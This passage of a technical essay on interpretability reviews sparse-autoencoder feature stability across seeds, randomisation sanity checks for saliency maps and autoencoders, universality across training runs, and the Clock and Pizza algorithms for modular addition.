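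The artificial data prove that the mechanism can work, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2. The real subspace is also much bigger than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features occupied about three fifths of the available dimensions, compared with four fifths for the stable ones. Any two subspaces that large will overlap considerably, so the agreement between their leading directions is stronger evidence than the overlap itself.

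### Do matching features do the same thing?

Even features that match by direction may not be interchangeable. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution from one layer and recorded the change δ in the model's output, then did the same with the feature's partner from another seed and recorded the change δ′. The error is

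ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over a set of images, and a pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or used an autoencoder whose dictionary directions had stayed random. The autoencoders learned from only 4,000 images, so larger training sets might give better results.

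Li also derived the error at the edited layer itself, which predicted the outcome at the output with at most 1.3 per cent mistakes on the first test images:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ measures how well the features' coefficients agree across the image patches, and r is the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. At the usual threshold of c = 0.7, the error is at least 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, even if the features are active in exactly the same places (ρ = 1). That is about twice Li's limit of 0.25, which requires a cosine of at least 0.87. A pair that counts as shared in the other studies can therefore have clearly different effects on the model.

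### What reduces the variation?

One option is to change the type of autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on GPT-2, with roughly the same number of active features. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
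|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU autoencoder had almost no unstable features but the worst reconstruction. The field example suggests one reason for its stability. The point's coefficients add up to 4 in the first description and 4.24 in the second, so a penalty on their sum can distinguish two descriptions that a TopK autoencoder treats as equal. Ordered dictionaries, which other researchers proposed in 2025, require the first few features to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, then require the same of a larger group that includes them, and so on. This gives the features a fixed order, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite the method as improving consistency.

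When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their TopK autoencoders from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off near 8 per cent. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens. But for BatchTopK, which limits the active features per batch, only 2 per cent of features matched the reference with 5 million tokens, 17 per cent with 25 million and 29 per cent with 50 million. For ReLU autoencoders, the share rose from 28 to 47 per cent. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a tool has found reproducible features.

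These percentages may overstate the agreement between runs with different seeds. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. The numbering is arbitrary, so this would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different weights. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that small-data and full-data runs will converge on the same features as the data grow, but only under several conditions, including that the loss has a single best set of features, apart from their order. If several bases are equally good, as in the field, adding data will not determine which one a run finds.

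Another remedy is to pool several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues merged the features of independently trained autoencoders, deleted near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its labels scored slightly better (0.850 compared with 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests that edit a concept by switching features off. The method requires training several autoencoders to get one, and it gains stability by leaving out features that seldom reappear. Some of the selected features became less reproducible during the further training, which suggests that the unstable directions help with reconstruction.

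Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to the loss:

λ (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live features that recurred across three seeds from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. Steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activations to change the text a model writes, succeeded in 13.0 per cent of attempts, up from 6.3 per cent. However, the penalty also killed about 90 per cent of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the setting used for steering. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600 shared features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared features grew much less than their share did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would give much of the same benefit, but they didn't test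 it.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trace part of the problem to the encoder. It estimates all the coefficients in one pass, often inaccurately, and training then adjusts the dictionary to suit these estimates. Their method, ConSDL, removes the encoder and searches for the best coefficients separately for each activation, in many small steps. Across four small image and language models, the mean cosine between matched features was 0.84, which was 17.6 per cent higher than the average of six existing methods but only 1.9 per cent higher than the best of them. The coefficients improved more, by 13.3 per cent over the best existing method. ConSDL takes more computation to train, and Choi and colleagues have not tried it on models with billions of parameters.

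The experiments also showed that a dictionary can get a better mean cosine, the usual consistency score, by containing the same feature many times. ConSDL penalizes similar features that are active together. Without that penalty, the mean cosine on the image model CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but the number of duplicates in the dictionary rose from one to 5,564.

### Starting every run from the same place

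Ordinary TopK autoencoders trained on DINOv2 with different random seeds learned dictionaries with a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.5. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) required every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or to stay close to one. They reported that this made the dictionaries much more stable without harming reconstruction.

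Brzozowski and Chung found that the comparison was flawed because all the archetypal runs started with the same dictionary, made from cluster centres in the data, and so agreed perfectly before training began. When they started the archetypal runs from different random dictionaries, the mean distance between them (1 minus the cosine) was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK autoencoders. They also gave an ordinary autoencoder the fixed start, using DINOv2 activations.

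| Autoencoder on DINOv2 | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, fixed start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary, fixed start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

The fixed start produced the agreement between runs, and the archetypal constraint reduced it. This test used only photographs of rabbits, and a similar test on language used one layer of a small model. The constraint might help elsewhere, but the published comparison didn't show that it does.

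The same reasoning applies to fixing a tool's seed. In the field example, a fixed seed could make every run choose east and north. A colleague could then reproduce a result exactly or track down a bug, but nobody would see that north-east and north-west are an equally good description. Researchers can only learn whether a finding depends on the starting point by running the tool from different ones.

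A shared seed can create false agreement between different analyses. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. Other researchers had used this collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of that matching probably depended on the shared seed.

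### Circuits from a sample of prompts

A tool that searches for circuits can give different results even if it generates no random numbers itself. A simple version replaces the signal on one connection at a time, measures how much the output changes, averages the change over a sample of prompts and keeps every connection whose average exceeds a chosen threshold. A different sample or threshold can produce a different circuit.

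Suppose that replacing a connection changes the output by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across prompts, and that the threshold is 0.09. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.20/√100 = 0.02, so the connection passes in about 69 per cent of samples. Two researchers with different prompts would disagree about it 43 per cent of the time. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.002 and the connection passes almost every time, but if the threshold were 0.11, it would almost always fail. More data removes the disagreement caused by sampling, but the result still depends on the threshold and on whether the replacement signal is zero, an average or the signal from another prompt.

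A researcher could repeat the search on many resampled sets of prompts and report how often each connection survives, much as Gerasimov and colleagues did for features. If the circuit consists of sparse autoencoder features, its parts can change with the tool seed as well. Song and colleagues give this as one reason why inconsistent features make circuits hard to replicate. (Different circuits may also reproduce the same behaviour equally well, which is a separate difficulty.)

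### Should consistency be a requirement?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat consistency as an essential test of a sparse autoencoder. If each run produces new features, nobody can replicate earlier findings, and researchers have to label the features again every time. Consistency matters even more when a company publishes features learned from private data, because outsiders can't check the features against it. They also think consistency is a realistic goal, since their TopK autoencoders reached a mean cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched features on language model activations. This is an average over all pairs, so it doesn't mean that 80 per cent of features were shared.

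They support the argument with a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. It assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most k features and that no two different combinations of k features give the same sum. It also requires a special set of examples. If n is the number of features, the theorem guarantees that

k · C(n, k)²

examples are enough, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. Any two dictionaries that fit these examples perfectly must then be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features. For the GPT-2 autoencoders with 16,384 features and k = 64, this comes to about 10³⁶³ examples, far more than any dataset could hold. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't promise it. The second assumption also fails for features that share a plane, since many combinations of them give the same point. The theorem shows how sparsity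 can make a dictionary unique without showing that it does so in a real language model.

Experiments on artificial data, where the true features are known, give more direct support. Choi and colleagues found that methods whose runs agreed with one another also tended to recover those features, with a correlation of 0.90. They caution that agreement alone doesn't prove that a method has found the true features.

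Paulo and Belrose instead take instability as a reason to doubt that there is one true list of the features a model uses. They see a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activation space. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, reports a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between features from different seeds. It similarly treats the resulting dictionaries as different but equally valid.

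Which view is right depends on what the user wants to claim. If a feature leads someone to suspect that the slide network relies on ink, they can erase the ink and measure the effect. The result of that test stands even if no other run would have produced the feature. Consistency matters much more when the claim is that a feature is absent. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and then verify, for instance, that it will never lie. About a third of the features in a typical Pythia run were absent from eight others, so failing to find a feature for deception in one dictionary would be weak evidence that the model has none.

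## Would the tool say the same about an untrained network?

The output of a tool that ignores the model can look convincing, unlike a blank grey square. A classical edge detector outlines the nuclei and ink on a slide identically every time, and the picture could pass for an explanation of the slide network. But it would draw the same outlines for a network that had learned nothing. Besides staying the same across tool seeds, an explanation of what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed.

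### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the second requirement into a test. They made a saliency map for a trained network, replaced learned weights with random numbers and made the map again for the same image. In the cascading version, they started at the output and randomised one more block of layers at each step until no learned weights were left, which took 17 steps for the image classifier Inception v3. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact.

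Another test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of those labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so a map that explains how images relate to labels should differ from the map for a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps didn't change no matter how many layers were random, and neither did those of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's maps by Guided Backpropagation's.

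Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results, and a four-pixel example shows why. Suppose the pixels have brightness 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the trained network's gradients are 2, −1, 1 and −3. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel's brightness gives 0, 0, 0.9 and −2.4. With random gradients of −1, 3, −2 and 1, the products are 0, 0, −1.8 and 0.8. The signs have changed, but the black pixels still score zero and the bright ones still stand out. In the experiments, the correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the bird from the photograph in the maps.

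The architecture can also produce outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with a single random 3×3 filter whose outputs are summed. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions around it are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map.

### Disputes about the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images may explain some of the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it, and correct maps of the two would then look alike. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the maps ought to differ. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided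 Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for an untrained one. These example maps come from artificial tasks, so they show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the weights, not that it usually does.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a more basic problem. Maps score better on the test the more they change, and pure noise changes completely. Gradients in common networks resemble noise, which may be part of why they pass. Binder and colleagues also pointed out that the lower layers stay trained for most of the cascade. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a correct map leaves the lake blank before and after the layers above are randomized. They measured faithfulness by covering image regions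 in order of importance and recording how the class score fell, and Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

The objection about lower layers doesn't apply at the last step of the cascade, when no trained layer remains, and Guided Backpropagation's maps still hadn't changed by then. The two findings are compatible because a map that mostly outlines the object will predict which regions matter as long as the network relies on the object. Such a map would be a poor way to discover that the slide network relies on ink.

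Researchers still use the cascade as a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of an image transformer and takes the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the maps show what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because noise would also score well on this check.

### Do perturbation methods escape?

Rumbelow defended query-only methods by arguing that these failures affected only some gradient-based maps and that perturbing the input avoids them. She was right about the first point, since Adebayo and colleagues tested only gradient-based methods and some passed.

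The second part has some support. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) argues that query-only methods must pass in principle, because they use only the model's outputs, and randomising the weights ruins those outputs. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) loaded weights from other vision tasks into a face-recognition network, and its perturbation method then produced nonsensical maps. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared lost its map when all the weights of a small network were random. The last two checks rely on example pictures.

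But the argument from principle proves only that the map will change somehow. In a linear model that multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, covering pixel i with black lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, which is exactly its gradient × input score. Occlusion therefore gives the same map as one of the methods with mixed results. The problem also affects nonlinear networks, because covering a black pixel with black changes nothing in any network. An occlusion map of a white digit on a black background will be blank outside the digit even if the network is untrained, and a user who looks only at the size of the scores may mistake the digit's shape for a finding about the network. Rumbelow's defence is therefore too strong, although keeping the signs of the scores and choosing a different covering colour would help.

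### Plausible features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on several versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network.

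| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Learned |
| Re-randomised throughout | As above | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | The model's actual starting weights | The model's actual starting embeddings |
| Control | Learned | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

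Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens and could use 32 features at once. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features per autoencoder, then took the fuzzing test on them. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

For the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped at every layer tested, while the control stayed near 0.5. Sixteen randomly sampled features from the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and control features from the first layers scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The randomised versions were also much closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of reconstruction. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. This agrees with a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues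 that label scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. The scores therefore became less informative as the models grew.

The features themselves were different. In a re-randomised model, one feature with the label "Adjectives describing size" fired only on the word "small" in its top examples. A feature of the trained model had a label about economic concepts and fired on "Development" and "Authority". Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy

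H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it stayed low.

High entropy alone does not show that a feature was learned, because the control's features also fired on many different tokens, with no pattern that a label could capture. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. An engine could test for this combination, but the test would miss anything the model had learned about a single word.

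### Why structure survives random weights

An autoencoder can find readable features in a random network because the text already has structure. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sum of a few features from a large set, with coefficients z, directions D and a little noise:

x = Dz + noise

If the layer multiplies this by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The coefficients are the same as before, and only the directions have changed. A coefficient that marked the word "small" still does, and an autoencoder can find its new direction as easily as the old one. The control prevents this by giving "small" a different vector each time it occurs.

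Real layers include nonlinearities as well as matrices. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks with ReLU units and found that the outputs looked sparse even when the inputs were unstructured. Random networks may therefore add apparent structure as well as preserve it, and the experiments don't determine which effect matters more in transformers. The results also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess models in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare in the way a word is.

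The label "small" correctly describes information that the random network carries. It is false only as an account of what the network learned, which is what Leap Labs promised an engine would provide. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may capture much more in trained models than in random ones, but they object that an average label score can't show this difference.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead

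In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the tool. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one baseline, they fixed the dictionary directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

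The soft-frozen autoencoders explained nearly as much of the variance as ordinary ones (79 per cent compared with 85), and their labels scored nearly as well (0.88 compared with 0.90). They equalled or beat the ordinary autoencoders in a test of causal editing, which tries to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

This baseline still leaves room for learning. A direction of length 1 can have a component of 0.8 along its random start and 0.6 along a perpendicular direction learned in training, and the encoder is trained without restriction. The stricter baselines did noticeably worse. With fixed random directions, the autoencoder explained 58 per cent of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for an ordinary one. Reconstruction and editing scores therefore reflect some learning. The probing result is more worrying.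 Probing tests whether a simple classifier can recognise a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single most useful feature. The autoencoder with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. They present all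 this as a criticism of the evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders as such.

A label's wording may be more informative than its score. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the text of a feature's label, it predicted with 88 per cent accuracy whether the feature was stable across tool seeds. Labels about fragments of words are especially suspect, because they are common among unstable features and randomised transformers also produce features with such labels.

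### Controls for an engine

Before an engine reports that the slide network has learned a feature for ink, it should run the same procedure on a re-randomised copy of the network. Ink is dark and looks unlike tissue, so an untrained network may well have one too. In that case the engine can still report the feature, but not as something the network learned. The copy should keep the mean and variance of each weight matrix, as in the experiments by Heap and colleagues, because a network's original starting weights can differ greatly in scale from its trained ones.

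Causal evidence needs the same control, because some methods can match even a random network to an algorithm it never learned. Erasing the ink will also shift an untrained network's scores, so the engine could divide the average shift by the usual spread of scores across slides and repeat the measurement on 19 randomised copies. If training made no difference, the trained network would show the largest of the 20 shifts only one time in twenty.

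A network trained on shuffled labels is a more demanding comparison, because it has learned something about slides but nothing general about malignancy. This control also works for a random forest, which has no weight matrices to scramble. However, it requires the training data and permission to retrain, and an outside auditor with only query access could use neither control. Computing time is another obstacle, since Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each version of their largest model. If the engine uses a sparse autoencoder, it should also train one with fixed random directions and report how far the real one outperforms it.

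A tool that outputs noise would pass the tests with random weights and shuffled labels, so an engine also needs to be tested on a case where the right answer is known. The espresso pictures are one such case, and networks with planted triggers are another. A hospital could train a copy of its network on slides where ink alone determines the label, then check that the engine reports ink.

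## Do two training runs of one network share an explanation?

Suppose an engine passes the tests with random weights and known answers, and gives the same report on a given network with every tool seed. The hospital trains its slide network ten times, changing only the training seed, and all ten networks classify new slides equally well. According to the engine, seven rely on ink and three on cell nuclei. The difference may well be real, because the training seed can change what a network learns. Erasing the ink from the slides can confirm the difference.

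### What an engine should report

Before an engine reports a difference between networks, it has to rule out its own instability as the cause. Two sparse autoencoders for one layer of Pythia 160M shared only 42 per cent of their features, so an overlap of 40 per cent between autoencoders for two separately trained networks would be very weak evidence that the networks differ. The engine should therefore run with several tool seeds on each network, and report a difference only if its results vary more between networks than within one. Cosine similarity can match features between two dictionaries of one network, but separately trained networks have unrelated activation spaces, so the engine has to match features across them by comparing the inputs on which the features fire.

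Some differences between networks are real but trivial, such as the order of the units in a layer, which is as arbitrary as the order of features in a dictionary. A layer of 96 units has about 10¹⁵⁰ equivalent orderings, and the training seed determines which one we get.

Once the engine has excluded these cases, it should explain each network separately and report how many of the runs produced each finding. The hospital will use one particular network, so it mainly needs the explanation of that one. The count shows how often training on these slides tends to produce a finding, but ten runs give only a rough estimate. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true share from about 35 to 93 per cent. An outside auditor usually has only one network, so they can't produce the count.

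### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar data learn similar features and circuits. Olah's team proposed it in 2020 as a speculative claim, and Barez and colleagues still list it among the field's core hypotheses. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) write in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that if it is largely true, researchers might build a periodic table of circuits and consult it for every new model. They add that if every model has completely different circuits, studying one in detail by hand makes less sense, and automated methods become more important. An interpretability engine would therefore be more valuable if the hypothesis were false, but each of its reports would apply to only one network.

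*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) divides the universality hypothesis into strong and weak forms. Under the strong form, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under the weak form, they share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

### Matching units between image networks

In *Convergent Learning*, an early test of this question, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four convolutional networks on ImageNet that differed only in their training seed and reached accuracies between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. They recorded every unit's activations on the validation photographs, then paired each unit with the most strongly correlated unit in the same layer of another network.

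| Convolutional layer | Units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A unit without a partner may still represent something that both networks have learned. One network might use six units to represent human faces and another only five, which leaves one of the six without a good match. To allow for this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, 4.7 units were enough for fairly good predictions in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but learn different bases for them, just as a field can be described by east and north or by north-east and north-west. The evidence comes mainly from the first two layers. In the other three, the predictions were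 poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not fully understand why.

Other measures compare whole layers and ignore the choice of basis. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, measures whether the same pairs of inputs are similar in both layers. Rotating the activation space does not change the result, so the two descriptions of the field would get a perfect score of 1. Two layers can therefore have high CKA even if few of their neurons match. Chughtai and colleagues doubt that such measures capture what researchers want to know, because networks can learn similar features in different ways.

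### Neurons that recur in language models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 medium models trained from different seeds, using activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron i in one model, they computed

excess = average over the other models of ( max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ̄(i, j) )

Here ρ(i, j) is the correlation with neuron j of the other model, and ρ̄(i, j) is the correlation with a random mixture of neurons from one of its layers. The subtraction is necessary because the best of many thousands of candidates will correlate with neuron i to some extent anyway. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, about 1.3 per cent, had an excess above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and was 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small.

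These shares are much smaller than the results for image networks, but the test was stricter. A neuron whose best partners correlate with it at 0.7 would count as matched for Li and colleagues, but its excess over a baseline of 0.3 would be only 0.4.

The recurring neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some fired on a single word or on words starting with a particular letter, others after a comma or in medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that such neurons appear early and that over 80 per cent of them still recur at later checkpoints. Removing these few neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse.

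Single neurons may be the wrong thing to compare, since many respond to several unrelated concepts. Larger patterns were more consistent. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a particular set of tokens became more common after about the middle of the network, and neurons that lower it outnumbered them near the end. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four training seeds of a small language model using susceptibilities, which measure how a model's parts respond to small changes in the data. The resulting maps had very similar large-scale structure, including a distinct region for spaces and line breaks. The study did not trace the source of the remaining differences.

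### Addition on a circle

Nobody knows the full correct explanation of a language model, so researchers also study networks small enough to analyze fully. A popular task is addition modulo p, in which the network must output the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by p. For example, 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. The prime 59, a common choice for p, gives 3,481 possible pairs. The network receives the numbers only as labels and has to learn a vector for each one.

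In 2023 Nanda and colleagues described how a small transformer solved this task with rotations, a method now known as the Clock. It places each number a on a circle:

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

The frequency k is a whole number that determines how many places apart consecutive numbers lie. The network then adds the two angles by multiplying and combining the coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

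sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Finally, it gives every possible answer c the score

Q = cos w(a + b − c)

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. On an ordinary clock face, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

With p = 59, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.994 at k = 1, but it scores −0.24 at k = 17. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies, and only the right answer scores high at all of them.

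### Slices instead of rotations

The Clock needs to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention can do. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, examined a transformer with constant attention, where this is harder. It also learned circles, but took the midpoint of the two numbers:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

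All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is. In the picture that gave the Pizza its name, the points nearest to each line form a pair of opposite slices. A network can find the slice with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

Q = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

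The extra factor makes the method weak when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles. It got 32.8 per cent of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91.4 per cent when they left it three.

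The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in this network's scores for each isolated circle, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. A tool given only the final answers couldn't distinguish the two methods, because both can be right every time. Raw scores would help, because with k = 1 the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair, while the Pizza gives it 1 when a equals b but only 0.03 when they are 29 apart.

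This disagreement is only partly due to training seeds. Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from constant to fully learned. Networks with more learned attention tended towards the Clock, and wider networks needed more of it before they switched. But behaviour also varied across seeds, and some networks seemed to combine the two methods. Only about a third of the single-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

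### The same method with different frequencies

Chughtai and colleagues extended the Clock to other groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where we combine two rearrangements by performing them one after the other. In their proposed algorithm, the network turns elements a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies these to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by

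tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Here it is highest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the Clock is a special case.

A group has several suitable families of matrices, called representations. One network trained on the 120 rearrangements used two, which together explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in its scores. Keeping only this part of the scores reduced the network's test loss by 70 per cent.

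Chughtai and colleagues found the same algorithm across groups and architectures, but different seeds led to different representations. In modular addition, each representation corresponds to a frequency. Four networks trained to add modulo 113 used these:

| Training run | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

Only 56 appears twice. Chughtai and colleagues regard their results as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

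Researchers disagree even about the shared algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues found a different mechanism in networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions. The two teams were explaining the same kind of network, so explanations can also differ depending on who produces them.

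### One description for both algorithms

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one method, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. As an example of the theorem, suppose we want to find a whole number below 91 (7 × 13). If dividing it by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, it must be one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If dividing it by 13 leaves a remainder of 10, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists.

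A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so this exact method isn't available. However, a frequency sorts the numbers into overlapping groups of neighbours on its circle. The neighbours of 27 are 26 and 28 when k = 1, but 20 and 34 when k = 17, because that frequency puts numbers seven apart next to each other. If we take three neighbours on each side, the group around 27 is 24 to 30 for k = 1, and 6, 13, 20, 27, 34, 41 and 48 for k = 17. The two groups share only 27. Real neurons respond to wider ranges, most strongly in the middle, so the network needs several frequencies.

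This explains why the choice of frequencies can be arbitrary. McCracken and colleagues prove that m randomly chosen frequencies are enough if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here n is the modulus, ρ is now the probability of success, and δ is the required lead over every wrong answer, as a fraction of the right answer's score. For n = 59, a 90 per cent probability and a lead of one tenth, five frequencies are enough. A modulus a hundred times larger needs nine. Almost any set of that size works, so there is little reason to expect different training runs to settle on the same one.

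McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves of the predicted form in networks of up to four layers, across different seeds and moduli, usually without loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the idea holds for modular addition. They also think it covers the mechanism that Stander and colleagues found, but they only conjecture that it extends to all other groups.

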